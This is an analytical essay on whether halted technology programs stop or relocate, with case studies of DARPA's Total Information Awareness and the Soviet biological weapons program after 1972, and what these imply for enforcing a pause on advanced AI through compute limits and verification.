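# Do cancelled technology programs stop or move elsewhere? The historical record and what it implies for an AI pause

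## What it means for a program to stop, move or wait

Technological restraint is a decision to hold back from developing or using a technology that people could otherwise pursue. Legislatures have done this by refusing funding, scientists by agreeing to postpone certain experiments, and states by signing treaties. Some researchers now want governments to be able to do the same with artificial intelligence, by slowing or halting the development of the most capable systems. It is hard to judge in advance whether such a halt would last, but there is a record of earlier ones. For each, one can ask how much of the work stopped, for how long, and what the evidence is.

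A decision to halt a program does not settle whether the work will stop, move or wait. In September 2003 the US Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program that aimed to detect terrorist plots by searching records of everyday transactions. "The lights are out," said Senator Ron Wyden, who had fought the program, in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Five months later Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, reported that some of the projects had moved to intelligence offices. A legislature can cut off a program's funding, but the researchers, the software and the demand for the work are still there immediately afterward.

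### Ways to halt work

Cancellation is the bluntest way to stop a program. A funder or legislature ends it, usually by denying it money. The 2003 ban, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), covered the program and "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government. Although that is about as broad as a funding ban gets, it had an exception for intelligence work described in a classified annex. Even without exceptions, a funding ban restricts only the funder's own money, so a company or a foreign government can lawfully continue the work.

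A funding pause is narrower, because people expect the money to come back. In October 2014 the U.S. government withheld new grants for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered experiments likely to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Officials could only encourage scientists who already had grants or other funding to pause voluntarily. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in under a year.

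A voluntary moratorium is a temporary stop that depends on the consent of the people doing the work. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force and no end date. It was to hold until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, and the signatories accepted that this might mean "postponement or possibly abandonment" of worthwhile experiments. According to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, bird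 flu researchers also observed a year-long moratorium before the 2014 pause, after the news in 2012 that two groups had made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets.

A treaty ban binds states and usually has no planned end. States that join the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties. The convention has no end date, but a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

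The remaining instrument limits something the work needs, rather than the work itself. For AI, the obvious candidate is the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a full version of this compute restriction. States would prohibit training above a set amount of computation, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and inspect one another. This is more practical than it sounds because a few factories make nearly all the high-end chips. Barnett would also restrict some research, since better methods can make up for missing chips.

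Export controls on chips are a much weaker measure than cancelling a program, and they change often. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the chipmaker Nvidia could legally export its China-specific chips from late 2022 to October 2023, and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. Because the restrictions switch on and off, a simple before-and-after comparison is not much use.

### Where the work can go

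After any of these decisions the work may

- end outright
- shrink
- wait, and resume openly later, perhaps under new rules
- carry on under another name
- move to another agency
- move to another country
- find private money
- continue in secret.

Displacement occurs when restricted work reappears in another agency, company or country, or at another level of secrecy. A change of name alone is simpler, because the same people may be doing the same work for the same funder.

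A large program can have more than one of these outcomes, because its projects, contracts and people can be separated. According to Sniffen, some of the Total Information Awareness projects ended and others moved, while a similar research program at another office continued undisturbed. In such a case, the question of whether the program stopped has no yes-or-no answer and requires an account of what happened to each part.

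### Leakage

Climate economists have a measure for this. When one group of countries limits its carbon emissions, factories may move to places without limits. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for research or for chips:

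leakage rate = increase elsewhere caused by the restriction ÷ reduction where the restriction applies

Suppose a country restricts a kind of research, and activity there falls by 80 units. (A unit could be an experiment, a salary or a million dollars.) Because of the restriction, activity in other countries rises by 20 units. The leakage rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, and the net reduction is 80 − 20, or 60 units, which is three quarters of the apparent reduction. A report that "the work continues elsewhere" could be true with a leakage rate of 2% or 98%, so such reports alone are little help in judging how much a restriction reduced the work.

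The leakage rate should count only activity "caused by the restriction". Suppose that activity abroad rose by 30 units, but 10 of those were coming anyway. Counting all 30 gives a leakage rate of 37.5% instead of 25%. The same problem arises with NIMD, a program that ran alongside Total Information Awareness. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) described it as proceeding quietly while the better-known program collapsed. But NIMD's sponsor had awarded the contracts in September 2002, a year before the vote in Congress. Its survival shows that Congress left similar work alone. People or projects may have joined NIMD after the vote, but its survival isn't evidence that they did.

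Leakage can also be negative, as *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* notes for climate policy. Research leakage would be negative if laboratories abroad saw the restriction and held back too. Leakage can also exceed 100% if a rival sees the restriction as an opportunity and adds more activity than the restriction removed.

The ratio treats all units alike, but 20 units of dangerous research in a secret laboratory with poor safety practice could be worse than the 80 units they replaced.

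### Delay

Durability is how long a restriction keeps total activity below what it would otherwise have been. A leakage rate doesn't measure this because it covers only one period.

In another invented case, a field does 100 units of work a year. A moratorium stops all of it for one year and nobody elsewhere picks it up, so leakage is zero. If the researchers then go back to 100 units a year, the field stays one year behind for good. But if they spent the year planning and return with a backlog, they might do 150 units in each of the next two years. By the end of the third year they would have done 300 units, the same as with no moratorium, so the only lasting effect would be on when the work was done.

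If the leaky restriction above achieves its net reduction of 60 units every year for ten years, it removes 600 units, while the airtight moratorium removed at most 100. A low leakage rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a restriction achieved unless we also know how long the restriction lasted.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was a delay of this kind. The National Library of Medicine's history, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, calls the moratorium "universally observed" and concludes that it slowed progress "briefly" before the work went ahead under official guidelines. It is hard to call that a failure, because the signatories wanted time to assess the hazards and got it. Some proposals for AI also aim only at delay. Pacing means deliberately postponing the arrival of AI of a given capability, without necessarily halting the work.

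How long a restriction is legally in force can differ from how long it affects the work. A treaty can stay in force for decades after a party resumes the forbidden work, and a short pause can have effects long after it ends if people have left the field in the meantime.

### What would have happened anyway

All these calculations depend on how much work would have gone on without the restriction, which nobody can observe. IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, describes the reduction as "relative to a baseline", and that baseline is an estimate. In the earlier example, work fell by 80 units. If the field was already losing funding and would have shrunk by 40 units anyway, the restriction removed only 40. The same 20 units abroad then make the leakage rate 50%, and the net reduction drops from 60 units to 20, although the observed figures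 are unchanged.

Political scientists have debated this problem in the study of treaties. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, and some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, counts the mistakes at concerts, and finds no more mistakes than in a district that made no cuts. She overlooks that the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that ask little of them. One therefore needs to know a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

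In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising tariffs again. A cut of 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers are specific to the model, but the general point is that compliance with easy agreements is weak evidence that states would comply with hard ones, such as a halt to a valuable technology.

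Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate statistically how much treaties change states' behavior from how much they attract states already willing to comply. She studied a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund make about currency restrictions, and found that signing had little constraining power once she allowed for the conditions that led states to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputes her statistical method and adds that a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their commitment. That seems logically right, but the size of each effect still has to be worked out case by case.

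The same uncertainty can also make restraint look rarer than it was. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or began. Unbuilt projects are mostly forgotten, and people who do remember them tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, so they give no credit to the decision to stop. Maas concedes that this assumption may sometimes be correct.

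### Work that continues in secret

A successfully concealed program looks the same as one that has stopped. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention in 1972 while, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was embarking on a massive expansion of its own program. In 1989 the defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed an effort that the federation describes as ten times larger than US or British intelligence had estimated. Even a sound method of calculating the treaty's leakage would have given a badly wrong answer if it relied on those intelligence estimates.

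This makes it easier to prove that a program continued than that it stopped. One defector or leaked budget can prove that work continued, but proving that it stopped requires access to every place where it might be going on, which outsiders seldom have. Verification means the methods outsiders use to check that a restriction is holding, such as inspections, satellite images, financial records and interviews. When verification is poor, finding no sign of activity is only weak evidence that work has stopped.

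Barnett expects the same trouble with AI. States may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers or classified research programs, and a state with nothing to hide would still have to convince its rivals of that. But few people can currently advance the most capable systems, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret program without anyone noticing. That advantage for inspectors would shrink if AI systems did the research themselves.

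### Measuring AI development

For AI, the "units" are usually quantities of computation. Training fits an AI model to its data, and training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

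Training compute measures the computation used in a finished training run. To measure the capacity for such runs, analysts convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

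Neither unit captures algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Better training data usually counts as algorithmic progress too, and may account for most of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers often do not disclose their training compute and few tests of capability stay useful for long.

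How long a compute cap works depends heavily on this number. Suppose, in another invented case, that a treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP and that some dangerous capability now takes 10^28, a hundred times more. If methods improve tenfold a year, the capability fits under the cap after two years. At twofold a year that takes between six and seven years, and at fiftyfold about fourteen months. This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that research continues at its old pace under the cap. Epoch AI reports evidence that many of the measured gains appear only when developers also train at larger scale. If that holds up, a compute cap would also slow algorithmic progress, and would work for longer than calculated here.

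## Total Information Awareness after 2003, traced through budgets and leaks

Soon after Congress banned Total Information Awareness, at least two parts of the program had new names and a new sponsor. Outsiders can trace some of the parts through budget papers, an audit and leaked emails, but only until early 2006. They can also roughly estimate from these records how much of the work moved.

### What DARPA was building

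The program belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military but does not use it. According to National Journal (2006), the idea came from Brian Sharkey, later an executive at the contractor Hicks & Associates, and his friend John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. They proposed it to defense officials shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks. In January 2002 DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office, which Poindexter ran.

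Total Information Awareness was based on the premise that terrorists preparing an attack have to travel, rent cars and buy things, and that these transactions form a pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, DARPA planned for analysts to imagine an attack, work backward to the steps it required, and turn those steps into a template that software would use to search large databases for matching records. The targets in DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) were patterns covering at least 90% of known past attacks by foreign terrorists and warnings within an hour of a triggering event.

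Strictly speaking, "Total Information Awareness" was the name of a small project that joined other projects' tools into a prototype. One of these, Genisys, would make it easy to query many databases at once. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery would pull names and relationships out of text such as intelligence messages and look for suspicious connections. Human Identification at a Distance would recognize people by face or gait. Genoa II would help analysts in different places reason through a threat together. Other projects translated foreign speech and text, predicted how terrorist groups would behave, or watched health data for signs of a biological attack.

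This structure made the program's size hard to state. A Pentagon official put the 2003 budget at $10 million, which was accurate only for the integration project. The Congressional Research Service counted $137.5 million for everything under Poindexter's office that year, and $317 million over three years.

Before Congress voted, DARPA was trying out the tools at other agencies. The main test site was an Army intelligence center at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and later housed the transferred work, had also experimented with them, according to National Journal.

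### Why Congress acted

The New York Times reported on the program in November 2002. Within days, several newspapers had attacked it and more than 30 civil liberties groups had asked the Senate to stop it, according to the chronology in *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, kept by the privacy organization EPIC. Critics also did not want Poindexter, who had played a central role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, to have access to the nation's credit card records.

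The program also faced a technical objection about false alarms. The Congressional Research Service worked through an example in which DARPA had already narrowed its search to 1,000,000 cases, 5,000 of them terrorists. The software flags 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. It therefore flags 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 other people, so investigators have to check 200 suspects for each terrorist they find.

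These assumptions aren't favorable to the program, though the Service presented them that way, because software that flags both groups at the same rate does no better than picking names at random. A 1% false alarm rate would produce 9,950 false alarms, or fewer than seven per terrorist. The worry about false alarms makes more sense for a search of the whole US population, where terrorists would be far rarer. Computer experts cited by the Service thought that even a highly accurate system might then produce 3 million false alarms a year. DARPA replied that it would tag suspects only after several separate checks.

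In February 2003 Congress gave the Pentagon 90 days to explain the program or lose the money. It also required specific approval before anyone deployed a component or transferred one to another agency, except for military operations abroad or foreign intelligence work against non-Americans. DARPA delivered its report in May and renamed the program "Terrorism Information Awareness". In July the Senate voted unanimously to block the funding anyway, and in August Poindexter resigned.

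### What the 2003 act ended and spared

The House's milder bill, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), would have let research continue but required Congress's approval before any agency deployed a component or transferred it to another agency. The conferees who reconciled the two bills chose the Senate's position and cut off the money. The section they wrote has no clause on transfers, perhaps because a ban on the whole program seemed to make one unnecessary.

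The final text, in the Congressional Record, barred spending on the program under either name, including the individual components DARPA had developed. The conferees also told DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately.

The conferees let DARPA keep four of the office's projects: the early warning system for biological attacks, two wargaming projects, and the work on foreign speech and text. They declared that these were not components of Total Information Awareness. That was partly a matter of labels, since DARPA had listed wargaming, health surveillance and translation projects in its 2003 budget among those that would feed the prototype. *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), a December audit by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, counted three of the four as originally part of the program.

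The exception for intelligence work covered "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". The National Foreign Intelligence Program, a largely secret budget, funded the tools, and a classified annex described them. Agencies could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The public text set no comparable limits on research.

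### Where the components went

People with direct knowledge of the contracts told Sniffen of the Associated Press in February 2004 that some of the 18 data-mining projects within Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery had survived. Congressional officials would not tell him which of Poindexter's programs had moved and which had ended.

Two years later Shane Harris, a reporter for National Journal, obtained internal documents and named two more. Both had gone to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), the sponsor of NIMD. ARDA was a small office with eight technologists inside NSA headquarters that funded speculative research for all the intelligence agencies.

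The table traces the program's components. Sums marked "planned" are DARPA's projections, mostly as the inspector general's office listed them. Years are fiscal years, which begin in October.

| Old name | New name | New home | Contractor | Sum | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Awareness Prototype System | Basketball | ARDA | Hicks & Associates, owned by the defense contractor SAIC | $19 million contract, late 2002 | Moved; funded until at least September 2004, then unknown |
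| Genoa II | Topsail | ARDA | SAIC, for the 2005 contract | $50.8 million planned, 2003–05; $3.7 million contract, October 2005 | Moved; losing its funding by February 2006 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Not public | Unnamed intelligence office or offices | Various, across 18 projects | $44.6 million planned, 2002–05 | Some projects moved; the rest unknown |
| Genisys (databases) | None known | None known | Not public | $22.8 million planned, 2003–05 | Lost DARPA funding; no known transfer |
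| Privacy protection research | None known | None known | PARC, a research center, among others | $13.8 million planned for the Genisys part, 2003–05 | PARC's work ended |
| Human Identification at a Distance | None known | None known | Not public | $32.2 million planned, 2002–04 | Lost DARPA funding; no known transfer |
| Misinformation Detection | None known | None known | Not public | $20 million planned, 2003–05 | Lost DARPA funding; no known transfer |
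| Social network analysis, activity monitoring and new face recognition | None | None | None known | $39.5 million planned, 2004–05 | Lost DARPA funding as they were due to start |
| FutureMAP (prediction markets) | None | None | Not public | $8 million planned, 2004–05 | Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003, before the ban |
| Biological warning, wargaming and language projects | Same names | DARPA | Not public | About $71.5 million requested for 2003 | Congress let DARPA continue them |

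The evidence that Basketball continued work from Total Information Awareness (TIA) is strong. Sharkey wrote to subcontractors that the loss of funding had caused uncertainty, but that "a new sponsor has come forward" and they would now call the work "Basketball". Another employee reminded the staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion." National Journal then found Basketball in a public Pentagon list of agreements for 2004. The entry called it a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would warn of threats and help officials decide what to do. The inspector general's audit lists a contract whose title has the same wording among those for TIA. The audit appeared two years before the article, so it independently confirms that TIA used this wording.

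The evidence that Genoa II became Topsail is somewhat weaker. Unnamed intelligence sources confirmed the renaming, and the government's announcement of the 2005 contract repeated the standard description of Genoa II almost word for word. That is persuasive, although agencies reuse wording.

National Journal concluded that the program "was stopped in name only", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Harris could not establish whether Basketball still existed in 2006. The Air Force laboratory that handled Topsail's contracts told the magazine that Topsail was being cancelled for lack of funds. Some contractors had also lost money. Doug Lenat, president of the software company Cycorp, told Sniffen that the closure of Poindexter's office had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in the company's budget.

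### How much of the program moved

Of the $137.5 million in the 2003 budget request, about $71.5 million was for work that Congress let DARPA keep. That figure includes all of a $13.4 million line that one of the spared language projects shared with another project. DARPA therefore had to give up about $66 million a year of work. The prototype and Genoa II made up $17 million of that. If both kept their full funding after the move, as National Journal reported, the leakage rate was 17 ÷ 66, or about 26%.

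Adding the $14 million for Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery raises the rate to $31 million of $66 million, or 47%, although Sniffen's sources confirmed only that some of those projects had moved. The remaining $35 million of work may have ended, or it may have moved without anyone telling a reporter.

Either percentage could be far from the true figure. DARPA had planned to expand Genoa II, so the 2003 request understates the funding planned for later years. ARDA may also have paid for its new projects by dropping old ones, in which case total research spending rose by less than $17 million. And if Topsail did lose its funding in 2006, the leakage rate was falling by then.

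Budget records are useful for tracing a cancelled program because contracts list titles, sums and sponsors, and officials tend to copy old descriptions into new documents. They are much less useful for judging a program's size once its funding is classified. The only Topsail contract on the public record, for $3.7 million, suggests a smaller program than DARPA had planned, but there may have been other contracts.

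The budgets and leaked emails don't show whether any analyst relied on Basketball, whose records it searched, or whether it ever found a terrorist. Leaks are probably also biased toward programs that continued, because an employee who sees a banned program running under a false name has more reason to call a journalist than one who sees a face recognition project quietly end.

### Transfer and resemblance

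Much of the case that Total Information Awareness "lived on" rests on programs that did similar things. Similar work counts as a transfer only if money, staff or software passed from the old program to the new one, and as leakage only if the ban caused that transfer. NIMD doesn't count as leakage because its contracts predate the vote, even though at least six of its contractors had also worked for Poindexter.

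Similar programs were easy to find. In May 2004 congressional auditors counted almost 200 data-mining projects across the federal government, either running or planned, according to EPIC. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) gives the histories of several that people often mention alongside Total Information Awareness:

- Able Danger, a military effort to map Al Qaeda's network, ended in January 2001, before DARPA's program existed.
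- CAPPS II, which would have scored airline passengers for risk, grew out of an order from Congress to check them against a watch list. The government abandoned it in 2004. Its replacement, Secure Flight, gradually dropped the risk scores and the data mining.
- MATRIX let state police forces search combined public records through a private company's system. By March 2004, 11 of the 16 interested states had withdrawn, and the pilot ended in 2005.

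None of these histories includes a transfer from DARPA, and they show that such work does not always survive. CAPPS II and MATRIX ran into the same objections and ended within two years of the ban. The fight over Poindexter's program may have helped to end them, in which case the ban also had some negative leakage, but both had legal and technical troubles of their own.

It is hardest to establish whether the NSA used TIA's tools in President Bush's program of eavesdropping on Americans without warrants, which the country was arguing over when National Journal published its story. TIA and the eavesdropping program had similar aims, the NSA had tested DARPA's tools, and ARDA had its offices inside NSA headquarters. But Harris wrote that the documents did not show the eavesdroppers using those tools. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, denied that this had happened as part of his own research,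 but could not speak for what the NSA did separately.

Even if the NSA used the tools, it could have got them during the tests, while the program was still legal and funded. The technology would then have spread before the ban, something no ban can undo, and the transfer would not count toward the leakage rate. Later NSA surveillance programs need the same scrutiny, because sharing a purpose with Total Information Awareness is weak evidence that they descended from it, particularly when the agency's job is to sift communications.

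Commercial data mining probably didn't come from DARPA's program, because credit card companies were already using it to detect fraud and DARPA hoped to borrow from commercial products. Sniffen reported that CAPPS II and MATRIX also used commercial technology.

### What Congress knew

The act may well have allowed the transfers. Genoa II was a collaboration tool and the prototype was for processing and analysis, so both fit the wording of the intelligence exception. Sniffen reported that Congress had "quietly agreed to continue paying" for software to gather foreign intelligence on terrorists. If the classified annex described the projects that became Basketball and Topsail, moving them was lawful and did not defy Congress. If it did not, they look very much like the "successor" programs and components that the act prohibited. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case because the annex is secret.

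Not everyone in Congress seems to have known. Senator Wyden had led the campaign against the program and sat on the intelligence committee. At a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on February 2, 2006, published as *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2007), he asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. According to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, said he did not know. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, said he had "no knowledge of that". General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, offered to answer in closed session.

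Harris presumed that the closed-session answer was yes. That was a reasonable guess, but officials often refuse to discuss secret programs in public whatever the truth is, so Hayden's reply adds little to the documents.

Meanwhile, public statements were misleading. The Washington Times (2004) reported in March 2004 that the Defense Department said it had not shared the program's data-mining technology. This may have been narrowly true, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises Congress, still listed the program as "now-discontinued". The exception may have made the transfers legal, but a legislator who relied on open sources would have had little chance to check whether the ban was working.

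### Safeguards lost in the move

While the program was public, DARPA had promised to build in privacy protections, including audit trails to record who had searched for what and "selective revelation", which hides identities until an analyst has permission to see more. The Pentagon had also set up an internal oversight board and a committee of outside advisers.

One piece of this work was the privacy appliance, which PARC was developing. The device would sit between the analyst and a private database, under independent control. It would remove private details from query results, block combinations of queries that could identify ordinary citizens, release names only to authorized users, and keep a log that nobody could alter. The National Research Council calls this project "an attendant casualty" of the 2003 vote. National Journal reported that the privacy technology in the prototype may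 also have been discontinued or scaled back after the move to ARDA, though it could not confirm this.

The Council concluded that Congress had driven data mining at the Defense Department out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions, and cut off research on protecting privacy. The Council relied on National Journal for its account of the transfer, so it does not independently confirm that account. It also slightly overstates the loss of legal restrictions. The 2003 act did limit how agencies could deploy the tools, although it did not repeat the earlier requirement that Congress approve each transfer.

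The legal scholar K. A. Taipale, whom the Council quotes, thought the ban was likely to prove a "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties, because an open program could have developed privacy protections under congressional oversight. His argument depends on DARPA keeping its promises, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Defense Department's Inspector General found that the three main contracts for the prototype did not require the contractors to deliver anything on privacy. A fourth agreement included one item of privacy work, from a subcontractor. Some of the privacy protections lost in 2003 were therefore only planned. The privacy appliance might also not have worked, since protecting each database separately does not guarantee privacy once someone merges them.

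The auditors recommended a formal privacy assessment before any research of this type continued, and an official to oversee it. The Pentagon agreed. But the audit came out in December 2003, more than two months after Congress ended the program at DARPA. The law also did not require such assessments for intelligence systems.

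## Biological weapons after the 1972 convention, known from defectors and inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The United States was already shutting down its program, but the Soviet Union expanded its own into the largest in history, which Moscow admitted only in 1992. Outsiders could trace Total Information Awareness through the wording of its contracts, but they had almost no such documents for the Soviet program. They learned about it from an accident, a few defectors and some tense site visits.

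### What the United States gave up

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defensive work such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had lobbied the White House, also warned that poorer states were learning from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

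The Army destroyed its anti-personnel agents at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas between May 1971 and May 1972, and had destroyed its stocks of crop diseases by early 1973. The main research center, Fort Detrick in Maryland, closed its offensive laboratories. The National Cancer Institute took over many of the buildings and opened a research center there in 1972. The Army laid off many of the scientists and technicians. Some found work at the cancer center or at the Army's medical institute for infectious diseases, which stayed at Detrick to develop vaccines and treatments. Defensive testing continued at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

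The halt was not quite complete. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officials had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, against Nixon's order. The amount was tiny compared with the Army's stocks, but it took five years for anyone outside the agency to find out, even though the president had given the order to his own government.

The line between defensive and offensive work is harder to draw. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that Pentagon staff had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, partly to see whether anyone would notice. Officials said both projects were defensive and used only harmless materials. The United States had not listed either in its annual declarations under the treaty, and a foreign inspector who found them might well have thought they were offensive work.

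Still, there is good evidence that the offensive program ended. Congress could see the budgets, cancer researchers moved into the laboratories, and in fifty years no former employee has publicly described a large successor. The lack of such an account is some evidence in itself, since American newspapers reported on a banned data-mining program within five months.

### What the convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins only in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering these agents and toxins. A second article requires states to destroy any banned items they already hold, or divert them to peaceful uses.

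Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention bans all relevant items unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But the same equipment can be legal in one building and illegal in the next, so an inspector has to work out what it is for. Article I of the convention doesn't mention research, which leaves much early work in a gray area.

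The convention does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them, partly because they had already decided they could do without the weapons. Complaints of cheating go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia each have a veto. Russia made the first such formal complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

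Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and defensive programs. According to CBW Events (2025), a record 117 parties, about three in five, filed one in 2025. The declarations are least informative about the countries under the most suspicion. According to the US State Department (2025), North Korea has filed only once, in 1990, when it had nothing to report, and Russia consistently reports that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research.

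### Biopreparat

The Soviet military began working on biological weapons in the 1920s. Much of the research was also useful for defense. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes a military institute that was making progress on a human anthrax vaccine in 1935, and more than 90,000 soldiers later received inoculations. Such vaccine work gave later officials a believable explanation for laboratories that also worked on weapons.

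*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the standard account by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, treats the years from about 1972 to 1992 as the program's second generation. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West in genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leader of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the government that the new molecular biology had military uses, and in 1973 and 1974 the government set up an organization called Biopreparat to pursue them. Biopreparat officially made medicines and vaccines for civilians, but army generals ran it, and it worked on weapons for the Defense Ministry.

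Estimates of the Soviet program's size vary. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before he moved to the United States, puts its staff at more than 30,000 and the whole program's at about 60,000. Other estimates run to 40,000 and 65,000. Western analysts have usually counted 40 to 50 sites in all, and some count about 18 for Biopreparat alone. The lowest count, three military organizations and twelve civilian ones, comes from a memo that the Politburo member Lev Zaikov sent to Mikhail Gorbachev in May 1990 and that David Hoffman published in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

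Zaikov had reasons to keep the number low, and Alibek may have had reasons to make his old employer sound formidable. But much of the gap probably comes from whom each man counted. Some Biopreparat factories made ordinary medicines and would have switched to weapons only in wartime. A count that includes everyone who worked in them exaggerates how many people were making weapons in peacetime.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

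In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American officials suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

US intelligence agencies already had some of the evidence, but according to the National Security Archive, analysts went back to that spring's satellite images and intercepted signals only after newspapers had reported the outbreak. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. This was suggestive, but several kinds of accident could have explained it.

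The dispute lasted for more than a decade, and good scientists got it wrong. In the 1980s Meselson himself found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues were able to go and interview survivors and victims' families, and local pathologists shared material they had kept from the autopsies. The team needed this evidence because the KGB had reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes.

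Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped the victims in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line farther south. The zone ran parallel to the wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and it is very hard to see why they would have formed a straight line downwind of the facility.

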